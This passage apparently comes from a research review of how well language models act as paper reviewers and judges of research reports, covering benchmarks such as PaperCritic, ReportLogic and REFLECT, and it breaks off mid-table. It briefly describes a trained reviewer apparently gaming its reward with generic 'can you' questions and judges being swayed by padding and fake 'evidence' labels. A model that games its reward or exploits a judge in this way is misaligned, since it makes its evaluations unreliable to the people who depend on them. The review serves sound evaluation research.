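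However, 15 comments praised the models for catching mismatches between different parts of a paper, which is close to what Dycke and Gurevych were testing. For example, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula of a paper on neural networks in physics with its algorithm and code, and found that a reader could not tell which version of the formula the paper had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

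These comments show that newer models sometimes trace a paper's logic, but not how often they fail to, because nobody had planted flaws in the papers or listed all their real ones. For example, a model reviewing the phone study could object that the survey of pupils was unreliable and that forty schools may not represent the rest. Both points could earn top marks even if the review missed the unsupported claim about cause.

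### Training a reviewer to look for serious problems

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) focused on whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. They asked models only for criticisms that could undermine a main claim, and excluded complaints about novelty or minor presentation issues. A good criticism had to be sound (its premises were correct) and substantive (it raised at least moderate doubt about a main claim or its central evidence).

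One dataset contains 23,215 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to an AI conference. People wrote 62% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 judged 27% of the criticisms to be both sound and substantive and 45% to be unsound. On a sample of 226, its verdicts correlated with three experts' verdicts about as well as the experts' verdicts correlated with one another (0.62 versus 0.60).

Ryu's team then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, called PaperCritic. It first learned to imitate the good criticisms. After that it wrote reviews of its own, and the training rewarded reviews with a high F1. In this study, precision is the share of a model's criticisms that are sound and substantive, and recall is the share of the known good criticisms that it also makes. On 100 test papers, PaperCritic had the highest F1:

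| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| PaperCritic's base model, before training | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

PaperCritic improves greatly on its base model, but its lead over the strongest competitors is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for its lead is −0.8 to 12.6 points over DeepSeek and 0.3 to 11.8 points over Claude Opus 5, so only the lead over Claude Opus 5 is statistically significant, and barely. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's and DeepSeek's reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If they had chosen at random, there would have been about a 23% chance of five or more preferring PaperCritic's.

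The study relied heavily on related models from one developer. GPT-5.4 labelled the criticisms, trained the smaller model that rewarded PaperCritic for soundness, and marked the final test. GPT-5.2 had written 73% of the good criticisms, so recall largely measures agreement with GPT-5.2. PaperCritic may have partly learned to write criticisms that these models rate highly. However, it still led when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, scoring 44.4% against about 33% for the other two.

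Claude Opus 5's results suggest that a strong model can raise most of the known serious concerns about a paper when asked for them. The test papers had about six such concerns each, and Opus covered nearly three quarters of them with eight criticisms per paper. But GPT-5.4 accepted only two or three of the eight. One criticism can cover several known concerns, which may explain part of the gap between coverage and acceptance. Some of Opus's criticisms may also have raised the right concern but included a false premise. Ryu's team attribute the leading models' low precision to unsupported claims, although correct but minor criticisms would lower it too.

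Further experiments trained PaperCritic with an incomplete reward. Without the reward for soundness, it still covered 53% of the known concerns, but its precision fell to 13%. A reviewer can find many real problems by objecting to nearly everything. Without the reward for coverage, precision rose to 65% and recall fell to 10%, because nothing rewarded the model for covering more than a few safe points.

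Even with the full reward, 72% of the model's criticisms after training contained the words "can you", usually in a request for more evidence. It had never used the phrase before this stage. The judge rated these criticisms sound more often than the others, which could be because they are better or because a question is hard to get wrong. "Can you show that scores would not have risen anyway?" is an excellent question about the phone study, but "can you provide more evidence?" would suit almost any paper. The model's definite corrections weren't always real. In one case, it marked an equation as wrong and gave a corrected version identical to the original.

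### Linking claims to evidence

To judge an argument in a long paper, a reviewer has to find the claim and its evidence, which may be many pages apart. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao et al., 2025) tests this step alone with the CLAIM-BENCH benchmark. Doctoral students marked the claims in 100 papers about AI and linked each one to its evidence, producing more than 300 claim-evidence pairs. Six models then searched the papers for the same passages.

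Claude 3.5 had the best F1 for claims (0.59), and GPT-4-Turbo had the best for evidence (0.47). GPT-4-Turbo found 69% of the evidence the students had marked, but only 34% of what it returned was evidence by their standard. When a second group of annotators re-marked 30 of the papers, their F1 with one another was 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence, which was better than the models but far from perfect.

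In CLAIM-BENCH, models found more evidence when asked about one claim at a time, but they also made more false links. Claude 3.5 produced 639 claim-evidence pairs this way, compared with 174 when it looked for all the claims first and then all the evidence. False links would be harmful in a review, because a model that links a claim to the wrong table may label a good argument unsupported. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge if the right table is enough to support the claim.

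In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) used 60 human reviews of 41 papers that an AI conference had rejected. They found 168 criticisms that disputed a claim, and could link 120 of these to a specific claim in the paper. They then tested four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1) on three tasks: matching a criticism with the claim it disputed, labelling the type of problem and making the criticism more specific, and finding problems with claims unaided.

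The models were about as consistent as the experts at labelling problems. For "insufficient evidence", agreement among the experts was 0.45 on a chance-corrected scale, and adding o1 to the group raised it slightly to 0.48. The models were worse than the experts at matching criticisms with claims, and they performed poorly when they had to find the problems themselves. So they could often recognise that a human-written criticism was about weak evidence, but were much less able to produce such a criticism from the paper.

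In a pilot, the experts also often disagreed about which claim a criticism targeted, with an F1 of only 0.29 for exact matches. A model that chose a different claim from one annotator was therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Why do the results differ?

Dycke and Gurevych suggest that some tests of automated reviewers measure memorization. A model can spot a mistake in a standard formula because the correct version appears many times in its training data, but memorization can't help it check whether a table in a new paper supports the abstract. They cite *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025), in which GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the known errors in real papers. The same model's reviews did not change significantly in response to the planted flaws, so the model's age can't explain the difference. Memorization is a plausible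 explanation, but neither study isolates its effect. The studies also used different papers and instructions, and one counted the errors found while the other measured changes in whole reviews.

The instructions may matter as much as the type of error. Dycke and Gurevych asked for an ordinary review, in which a model also has to assess originality, clarity and everything else on the form. A model might overlook a flaw there but find it when asked directly whether the conclusions follow from the results. *FLAWS* (2025) tested models more directly, inserting errors that invalidate a paper's central claims and asking five models to locate them. PaperCritic's test was also direct. Neither study compared its results with ordinary reviews of the same papers by the same models.

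CLAIMCHECK offers the closest evidence that telling models to look for faulty reasoning helps, since the same models did better with a human criticism than without one. But a written criticism helps far more than such an instruction, because it identifies the fault. Direct questions can also produce false alarms. In the PaperCritic test, Claude Opus 5 filled its quota of eight criticisms for every paper.

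Newer models are probably better at following a long argument, and the agents in Kim's study had tools that the older reviewers lacked. However, newer models did not score higher in the only direct comparison of model generations in these studies, which used an automated benchmark that Kim's team built from 78 of their papers. The benchmark measures how many of a model's criticisms are fully positive and how many of the best human criticisms it also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same F1 as Opus 4.5 (50.5% against 50.9%), GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 (41.4% against 47.4%), and Gemini fell from 44.1% to 22.6% between versions 3.0 and 3.1. GPT-5.4 scored lower partly because it wrote fewer criticisms. It reached 58.6% in the later version of the team's reviewer, with the higher limit of 15 criticisms. The benchmark measures agreement with human reviewers on every kind of problem,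 so these scores don't show whether newer models are better at detecting faulty reasoning.

Dycke and Gurevych have released their edited papers, which a tester could use to separate these explanations. The tester would give each flawed paper to an old model and a new one, first asking for an ordinary review and then asking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Adding versions with a mistake in a well-known formula would test the role of memory. The harmless versions would show how often each model objects to reasoning that the edits left intact. A person would check whether each reply names the planted flaw, so a model couldn't get credit just for sounding more critical.

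## Can automated judges find weak reasoning in long research reports?

Automated judges can often predict which of two reports trained readers will find better argued, but they frequently miss a single flaw planted in a long text. Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. ReportLogic, which Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026, compares judges' verdicts with people's. REFLECT, released in May 2026, tests whether judges detect flaws planted in the work of deep research agents. Citation audits of such reports instead check whether the sources support the sentences that cite them.

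### Eight things to look for

Zhao's team designed ReportLogic for a reader who wants to find a report's main claim, follow the text that leads to it, and see why the evidence supports it. They divide the task into three layers and eight dimensions:

| Layer | Dimension | What the reader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Task alignment and claim clarity | Does the report answer the question and state a clear main claim? |
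| Macro | Global coherence | Do the sections follow a sensible order and lead to the conclusion? |
| Macro | Internal consistency | Do numbers, definitions and positions stay the same? |
| Expositional | Concept introduction | Does the writer explain new ideas before relying on them? |
| Expositional | Local coherence | Does each paragraph connect with the next? |
| Structural | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Is there enough evidence on the point at issue? |
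| Structural | Warrants and causal reasoning | Does the writer explain why the evidence supports the conclusion? |
| Structural | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does the writer deal with exceptions and uncertainty? |

The structural layer is the closest to cogency. The phone passage fails all three structural tests because it gives no scores from other schools, doesn't explain why the ban would account for the rise, and states its conclusion without a qualifier.

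Real reports have similar gaps. Zhao's team cite a market report on cell lysis devices, which break cells open so that laboratories can study the contents. The report says that the growth of the biomedical industry has driven demand for the devices. The gap is easy to miss because the claim is plausible, but the team object that it skips the steps in between, such as laboratories handling more samples, falling behind at the lysis step, and buying more machines.

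Contradictions should be easier to demonstrate. A report on China's social strata puts 1%, 10% and 45% of households in three strata, about 80 million households in another, and 25% in the rest. There are about 320 million households by the report's figures, so 80 million is another 25%. These shares add up to 106%, even without the richest stratum.

The judge in ReportLogic is instructed to ignore factual accuracy and style, so a report could score well despite false premises or bad citations.

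### A rubric for each pair of reports

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads each pair of reports and writes a rubric, or set of marking criteria, with eight questions, one per dimension. Each question comes with an example of good and bad practice and a hint about where to look. For two reports on carbon taxes, one question might be, "Which report gives more specific evidence that the tax cuts emissions and explains how that evidence justifies the conclusion?"

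Tailored questions made Zhao's annotators much more consistent, but general definitions of the eight dimensions helped almost as much:

| Instructions | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General definitions of the eight dimensions | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Questions written for the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Tailored questions raised agreement (kappa) on qualifiers from 0.67 to 0.74, but agreement on warrants was 0.73 with or without them. Agreement on internal consistency was lowest, at 0.42 even with tailored questions. Perhaps annotators found different contradictions, or kappa was low because few pairs differed on this dimension.

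Kappa also rose faster than raw agreement. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from those two figures, fell from about 53% to 37%. Chance agreement of 53% is possible only if one of the three verdicts (A is better, B is better, or a tie) made up more than half of the total. So the rubrics changed how often people chose each verdict as well as how often they agreed.

This makes the higher agreement a little harder to interpret. Three people who answer Claude's questions with Claude's examples in front of them may agree because the questions and examples draw their attention to the same issues. If no question covers a missing comparison, all three may overlook it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying rubrics without human data made automated judges agree more with each other but not with people. Zhao's annotators could reject a badly formed rubric,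 but a well-formed rubric can still contain the wrong questions.

### Matching the readers' verdicts

Zhao's team also trained a judge of their own, LogicJudge, on about 30,000 comparisons labelled by three leading models. They kept a comparison only if the three models agreed and their verdict stayed the same when the reports swapped places. They then tested LogicJudge and 16 other models against the majority verdict of three experts. The questions came from a deep research benchmark and from two question-and-answer sites, Zhihu (Chinese) and Quora (English). These are some of the results:

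| Judge | Deep research | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.50% | 75.00% | 73.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.53% | 71.70% | 69.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.63% | 74.00% | 70.00% |
| GPT-5 | 62.75% | 71.60% | 70.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.76% | 64.00% | 68.00% |

A judge gets credit for a pair of reports only if it picks the experts' winner whichever report comes first. If every pair has a winner, a judge that always prefers the first report will score zero, and one that picks at random each time will average 25%. GPT-5 scored 62.75%, but it may have picked the right report in one of the two orders for some of the other 37% of pairs. The annotators' 82% agreement isn't a comparable ceiling because they didn't have to pick the same winner in both orders.

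LogicJudge's lead is small. On the deep research set, which has only 102 pairs from 17 questions, it beats Qwen3-Max by a single pair. On the larger sets it beats the next best judge by one to two percentage points. Its training may have helped mainly by making it consistent, since the team selected training labels that stayed the same when the pair was swapped, and the test rewards the same consistency. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.0% to 41.9% on Zhihu in its "thinking" mode.

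### Length, headings and the word "evidence"

An automated judge can agree with readers without detecting the faults they noticed. To test this, Zhao's team had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit 300 reports, and two annotators screened the edits. Some edits damaged one dimension of a report's quality. In a report on financial technology, for example, Gemini changed the "potential" creation of a new market infrastructure to "inevitable" and described the remaining challenges as minor adjustments.

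Other edits changed only how the argument was presented. Repeating a report's points in other words swayed judges most consistently, and it influenced LogicJudge too. Headings and numbering also swayed some judges, as did "evidence illusion", which labels statements already in the report as evidence without adding anything new. Tests of authority bias, by contrast, add invented references. Extra hedges had the least effect, which is slightly surprising because removing unsupported qualifications lowered the automated reviewers' scores in Liao's study.

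The team count a tie between the original and the damaged report as a failure, because the judge didn't penalise the damage, but they count a tie between the original and the padded report as a pass. A judge that rated every pair equally would therefore fail every damage test and pass every presentation test, so the two failure rates are not comparable.

The judges also had help that an editor would lack. Claude wrote the rubric for each test after reading both the original and the edited version, so it could write questions about the specific difference between them.

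OpenAI's o3 failed to catch missing warrants and broken links between sentences more often than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. But when o3 did mark down a damaged report, it was better than most judges at marking down only the damaged dimension. Zhao's team suggests that o3 tends to work out the missing step and then read the argument as if the writer had stated it. That would explain both results, but the test records only verdicts, so o3 may instead have overlooked the gap or thought the step too obvious to state.

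### Judges that repair the argument

Readers normally fill in unstated steps. Few people who knew the nationality rule would object to "Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British subject." This becomes a problem when a judge supplies a missing step and then credits the writer with the completed argument.

Suppose a judge reads the phone passage and assumes that scores in schools like these hardly change from year to year. That premise makes the case for the ban much stronger, but the writer never stated it, and someone who sees only the verdict won't know that the verdict depends on it. The same problem arises when a translation into logic adds a premise without flagging it. A judge with more background knowledge may be especially prone to filling gaps, because it can supply more premises that would make an argument work.

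A tester could check for this habit by changing the phone ban to a ban on blue carpets and leaving everything else the same, including the survey about distraction. A judge could reasonably think the phone ban is more likely to have worked. But neither passage includes the comparison with other schools, so a judge that assesses what the writer provided should find the same gap in both.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, has a clear example of judges supplying a missing premise. One solution concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers, but omits the rule that links those properties to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language models judging it accepted it. They may have taken the rule from the puzzle itself, in which case the conclusion was right and the solution was only incomplete. In a research report,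 the missing premise might be false.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked four fairly small models whether the answer followed in worked solutions to school maths problems. When a required step was deleted, the models still accepted between 78% and 99% of the solutions. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, rejected 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. To notice a missing step, a model has to work out what should have been there, whereas an invented fact appears in the text.

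Madiraju points out that a judge may fairly pass a solution with a missing step if a reader can infer that step from the rest, so these pass rates don't show that the judges accepted bad reasoning. In the phone passage, however, nobody can infer the comparison scores from the other sentences.

Repairing an argument by adding a missing premise can be useful if the judge shows the repair. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives the example of a tweet arguing that an injection was "not a classic vaccine" because a woman got sick from the thing she was vaccinated against. The annotators added the premise that if someone gets sick from the very thing they were vaccinated against, it isn't a classic vaccine. This premise makes the argument valid and its weak point easy to see, because ordinary vaccines sometimes fail.

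Some developers now write rules against silently repairing gaps in an argument. The grading instructions in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) allow a reconstruction to add a premise that the original clearly implies, but penalise one that fixes a gap the original never addressed. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, instructs its citation checker not to infer missing premises. Such instructions are easy to add, but a tester would still need arguments with planted gaps to check whether the judge follows them.

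### Planting flaws in an agent's work

REFLECT has 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy containing one planted flaw. The flaw is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools such as search in 132, and in the finished report in 200. The best overall scores were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, the last two from GPT-5.3-codex.

"Reasoning" here means the agent's log of planning and searching, not the argument in its report. In one pair, an agent looking for dark matter results should move on to a second experiment, but in the flawed version it repeats its search for the one it has already covered. An agent can write a well-argued report after a wasteful search, so the 45.7% is weak evidence of whether judges can assess an argument.

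The 200 flawed reports are more relevant, but they contain seven kinds of flaw, and some have nothing to do with reasoning. One edit changes "admits" to "admit", which is only a grammatical error. Another replaces selenate with selenite, a different compound, and a judge would need chemistry or the source to notice. Only two kinds come close to testing an argument:

- **Evidence omission** (28 pairs) removes the support for a claim. One edit keeps the claim that a United Nations water target is connected to other development goals but deletes the specific connections.
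- **Incoherence** (29 pairs) includes contradictions and gaps in reasoning, but also poor organisation. One original recommends one way of modelling traffic when congestion is predictable and another when the delivery fleet itself causes it. The edit swaps the two recommendations, so each applies to the wrong case.

### Why a judge can score zero

REFLECT, like ForceBench, counts ties as failures, so a judge has to score the original higher than the flawed copy. When Qwen3-32B scored whole logs, its accuracy was 0%. Most of these failures were probably ties, since a judge is unlikely to prefer the flawed copy every time. One bad step in a long log probably wasn't enough to change the score on a coarse scale.

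A judge with low accuracy can therefore still have some ability to detect flaws. Suppose a judge gives equal marks in 70 pairs out of 100, favours the original in 25 and favours the flawed copy in 5. Its accuracy is 25%, half that of a coin toss with no ties. But in the 30 pairs where it gave different marks, it favoured the original five times out of six. The ties are still failures for an editor, because a flaw that doesn't change the score won't attract attention.

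### One piece at a time

REFLECT's developers also had four judges score a single step of the log or a single chunk of the report. With a rubric, all four did better this way:

| Judge | Whole report | One chunk | Whole log | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 0.7% | 20.0% |

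Some of this gain comes from telling the judge where to look, since it receives the piece that differs between the two versions. An editor doesn't know which of a long report's many pieces is faulty and would have to check them all. REFLECT only compares the scores of two versions, so it doesn't measure how often a judge would object to a sound piece.

Judging a report in smaller pieces also hides flaws that depend on the rest of the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they could see all of it. Weak reasoning can be hard to spot for the same reason. For example, "The ban therefore raised scores" looks fine by itself, and a judge can see the fault only if it also sees that no other sentence mentions schools without a ban. A useful piece would contain a conclusion and all the evidence offered for it, even if they are many pages apart,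 so the judging system would first have to find that evidence.

### Side by side, and against the sources

The most accurate settings in REFLECT, which were also among the most expensive, showed the judge both versions at once and had it reason before answering. A judge that sees both versions can look for what changed and decide which is better. That suits a developer choosing between drafts, but an editor with one report rarely has a clean copy to compare it with.

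Accuracy fell when a judge had to score the original above every one of four to seven flawed alternatives, and it fell most for the logs. A drop was almost inevitable because each added alternative is another chance for error. If a judge scores the original above any single flawed version 55% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will score the original above all the alternatives only about 9% of the time when there are four.

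Judges were especially poor at verifying evidence. Several leading models noticed fairly easily when an agent had chosen the wrong tool, but found it much harder to tell whether a retrieved source supported the agent's claim. REFLECT's overall scores therefore combine failures to check evidence with failures to follow an argument.

Strong judges can detect more flaws than their whole-report scores suggest, but even when given the right chunk of a report and a rubric, the best of the four missed 43% of the flaws.

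### Why the percentages don't compare

LogicJudge's 74.5% and GPT-5.3-codex's 47.5% measure different things, so they don't show that judges are better at assessing logic than at finding flaws. In ReportLogic, a judge is correct when it picks the report that most of the experts preferred. The two reports may differ in many ways, so it could sometimes choose correctly on style alone. In REFLECT, the judge must pick the version without the planted flaw, and the two versions are otherwise almost identical. Coin-toss verdicts would score 25% in ReportLogic, while a judge that guesses in REFLECT could score anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how often it declares a tie.

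ReportLogic's 300-report test is closer to REFLECT because it also plants flaws and counts a tie as a miss. But ReportLogic's judges compared the two versions directly, using a rubric written for that pair, while most of the REFLECT results above come from scoring each version separately.

Both benchmarks suggest that specific questions help judges assess finished reports. In ReportLogic, judges agreed with people most when they had a tailored rubric, less with general definitions and least with no rubric. In REFLECT, rubrics raised accuracy on reports for all four judges. When scoring single chunks, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 23.2% without a rubric to 56.9% with one. Results on the agents' logs were mixed. When scoring single steps, Qwen3-32B fell from 34.3% without a rubric to 21.4% with one. Some of REFLECT's gains may come from the scoring scale. For the logs, prompts with a rubric require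 three or four separate marks, while those without require only one. If the prompts for reports do the same, a rubric gives the judge more chances to avoid a tie.

ReportLogic also divides the judge's task, but by type of fault instead of by location, with a separate question about warrants. The judge still receives the whole report, so it can connect a conclusion with evidence far from it in the text. Neither benchmark tests which division works better for finding weak arguments.

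### How far do rubrics help?

Results from other studies are less consistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared judges with experts on several kinds of long text. On 200 deep research reports, a rubric raised seven judges' agreement with the experts by 11 to 31 percentage points. When the same judges ranked scientific surveys by content, a rubric made all seven less accurate. The judges were assessing general quality, so these results may not apply to reasoning, but they are a good reason to test a rubric on the kind of report it will be used for.

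Rubrics can work well when each item is specific. On the financial reports in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), models agreed with experienced analysts on 84.8% of rubric items, while two analysts agreed with each other on 81.1%. Judging whether a report meets a specific item is probably easier than judging whether its argument works.

Good reports may be the hardest for judges to assess. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges' verdicts on rubric items for three research systems. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest, and only 0.31 on the strongest system's most important items. If that system met nearly every item, kappa would be low even with few disagreements, so these figures may overstate the judges' inconsistency.

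*RubricAtlas* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether judges find weak reasoning. Judges apply its ten rules to check, among other things, whether a report skips a necessary step, overstates a cause, or draws a conclusion broader or more certain than its support allows. On that last rule, two judges' results for whole systems had a correlation of 0.91, but their kappa on single questions was never above 0.29. Averaging over many reports evidently removes much of the disagreement. A developer could use such judges to compare systems, but an editor checking whether one report overstates its conclusion might get a different answer from each judge.

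For the phone passage, a good rubric question would be whether the writer gives scores from similar schools that kept phones. Almost any judge could answer that, but whoever wrote the question has already found the flaw. In ReportLogic, the model writing the rubric can compare two reports, and one may contain evidence that the other lacks. With only one report, an editor could have a model write the questions from the research topic before giving it the report, so that the writer's argument can't influence them. A tester could then leave needed comparisons out of reports on many topics and count how often the questions cover them.

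## Does retrieved evidence make an automated judge reliable?

A judge given the relevant sources makes far fewer mistakes than one given only the text being judged, but it still isn't reliable. Its search may return the wrong pages. The judge may also misread the right ones, accept them too readily, or reject them because they conflict with its training. Even perfect evidence about every claim would not show whether the conclusion follows from those claims.

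### Errors the text doesn't show

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that nobody could find by reading the system's answer alone. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that was given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. But one of the passages gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the judge flagged the mistake once it was given the passages.

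Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source matters using 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

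In a second experiment, on 166 answers, the team varied whether the judge saw the question, the source, and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error. Seeing the source raised the judge's recall (the share of marked errors it found) by 0.322. The list of requirements reduced false alarms the most, and seeing the question improved neither recall nor the false alarm rate.

The recall figure is less secure than the balanced-accuracy result because it depends on a language model to decide whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger set of 400 answers, the judge's recall by this method was 65% without the source and 91% with it. By a stricter method, which counted only overlapping quotations, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Judges without the source complained about most of the text, so they were bound to quote most of the errors. In an analysis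 the team had committed to in advance, which included the type of judge as a fourth factor, the source accounted for a gain of only 0.105.

Missing evidence does more harm when a writer acts on the judge's comments. In one of the team's tests, models revised their answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models received only a request to revise, the share rose to 87%.

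Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim isn't in the writer's sources. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommended dosage, which a judge may need to compare with current prescribing information. If the judge never learned that information and can't look it up, it has to rely on whatever it did learn. The survey warns that such a judge may also mark down a valid new approach because the approach is unfamiliar.

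### Where a search can fail

A judge that has to find its own evidence can fail at any of five steps. Suppose it is checking sentence 4 of the phone passage, "The ban therefore raised scores".

1. **Forming the query.** A search for "benefits of phone bans" will tend to return pages that favour them.
2. **Finding the passage.** The best study may be behind a paywall, or the search engine's excerpt may leave out the result.
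3. **Choosing among passages.** If the search returns a trial, a press release and a forum post, the judge may choose the one whose wording is closest to the claim.
4. **Reading.** The trial may report a rise only for low-scoring pupils, and the judge may overlook "only".
5. **Combining.** One study may find a rise and two others none, and the judge has to work out what they show together.

Small failure rates at each step add up. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, three steps all succeed 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and all five succeed 59% of the time. A judge can still reach the right verdict after a failed search. If the judge in the three-step example guessed yes or no at random whenever its search failed, it would be right about 86% of the time, but more than a quarter of its verdicts would have no evidence behind them, and a reader couldn't tell which ones.

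### From SAFE to judges that can decline

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, the early template for this kind of checking. SAFE splits a long answer into single facts, then has a language model search the web for each one and decide whether the results support it. Because SAFE looks for its own evidence, it can catch a faithful summary of a mistaken page, which a citation check would pass. But it checks each fact separately, so it doesn't test whether one follows from the others.

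Later systems gave the judge more control. SAGE (2026) searches repeatedly and combines what it finds. The judges in You's survey can also plan their checks, run code, keep notes, or divide the work among several models. You and colleagues compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly measured agreement with people's preferences, which may not require much outside evidence.

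The researchers behind SAGE have since built a judge that searches only when it is unsure and declines to answer if searching doesn't help. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, give it a question and an answer, and it outputs "True" or "False". Its uncertainty depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to "True":

U = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

U is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 0.5. The system then applies two cut-offs, t₁ and t₂:

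1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If U ≤ t₁, the system accepts it.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the original question and adds the top three results to the prompt, each with a title, an excerpt and an address. The judge decides again, and if the new U ≤ t₂, the system accepts the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person.

This rule does not catch a judge's confident mistakes, because a confident first verdict never triggers a search. One judge in the study called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The search results showed that it was Johnny Depp. If the judge's probability for its verdict was as high as its wording suggested, the system would have accepted the mistake.

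### What the guarantee covers

Badshah and colleagues choose the cut-offs using practice cases whose correct verdicts are known. They pick the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts below a limit, such as 20%. A low error rate on the practice cases could be luck, so they compare the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. For example, 80 errors in 500 accepted verdicts is 16%, and the 95% upper bound is about 19%, which is within the limit. Eight errors in 50 is also 16%, but the bound is about 27%, which is above it.

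The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts as a group, so with a 20% limit, up to one in five can be wrong, and nothing identifies which. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the practice cases, with the same judge and the same model writing the answers.

The guarantee holds only for cut-offs chosen before looking at the practice cases, but the main results use the best pair found by searching through many. Average error rates still stayed within the limit in every test. The team also tried a stricter calculation that accounts for the search, but it can sharply reduce the share of verdicts the system accepts, which fell from 82% to 5% on one set of questions.

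The "known" verdicts in the main results came from another small language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with that model. This disagreement rate is the judge's true error rate only if the model makes no mistakes.

Search results also change over time, so the team repeated its searches for two question sets after about three months. The average overlap between the old and new top-three results was 0.47 for one set and 0.40 for the other, where sharing two of three pages scores 0.5. Error rates still stayed within the limits.

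### How much did searching help?

In these results, Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged its own answers. The last two columns show how many verdicts the system could accept with a 20% error limit.

| Question set | Correct from memory | Correct with search | Accepted, memory only | Accepted, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
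| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% |

Searching clearly made the judge more accurate. The share of PopQA verdicts it could accept rose from 3% to 100%, but this exaggerates the improvement, because a judge that is right 88% of the time can accept every verdict and stay within a 20% error limit. With a 5% limit, none of the four judges in the main results could accept more than 21% of its verdicts on any question set. Replacing U with a score trained to predict whether a verdict was correct raised Qwen3-8B's accepted share on PopQA from zero to 71% at the same 5% limit, but the share was 2% or less on the other three sets.

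Some of the increase in accepted verdicts also did not come from evidence. In one control, the judge received the search version of the prompt without any search results. On HotpotQA, this alone raised the accepted share from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. (Badshah's team write that controls without retrieval reached at most 7%, but their table gives 57% for this one.) Perhaps the prompt without results made the judge more sceptical, which would raise the accepted share if many of the answers were wrong.

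More search results didn't help either. When the team gave a judge nine results instead of three, the accepted share barely changed on three question sets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA. In Onweller's tests, reports based on more searches also had less accurate citations.

Badshah's team sort the errors that searching failed to correct into four classes:

- **Off-topic results.** An ambiguous question led to a search that missed the evidence.
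- **Insufficient evidence.** The excerpts were partly relevant but lacked the fact the judge needed.
- **Faulty reasoning by the judge.** The evidence was there, but the judge still got the verdict wrong, for example by answering "False" because the wording didn't match exactly.
- **Disputed marking.** The answer was close in meaning to the reference, but the automatic marker counted it as different.

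Better searching could fix only the errors in the first two classes. The team don't report how common each class was, so it's hard to estimate how much a better search engine would help.

### A source or a reference answer?

Many test sets include a reference answer, which can be given to the judge instead of the source to keep the input short. Kumar's team tried this on two tasks and measured balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

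| What the judge saw besides the text | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
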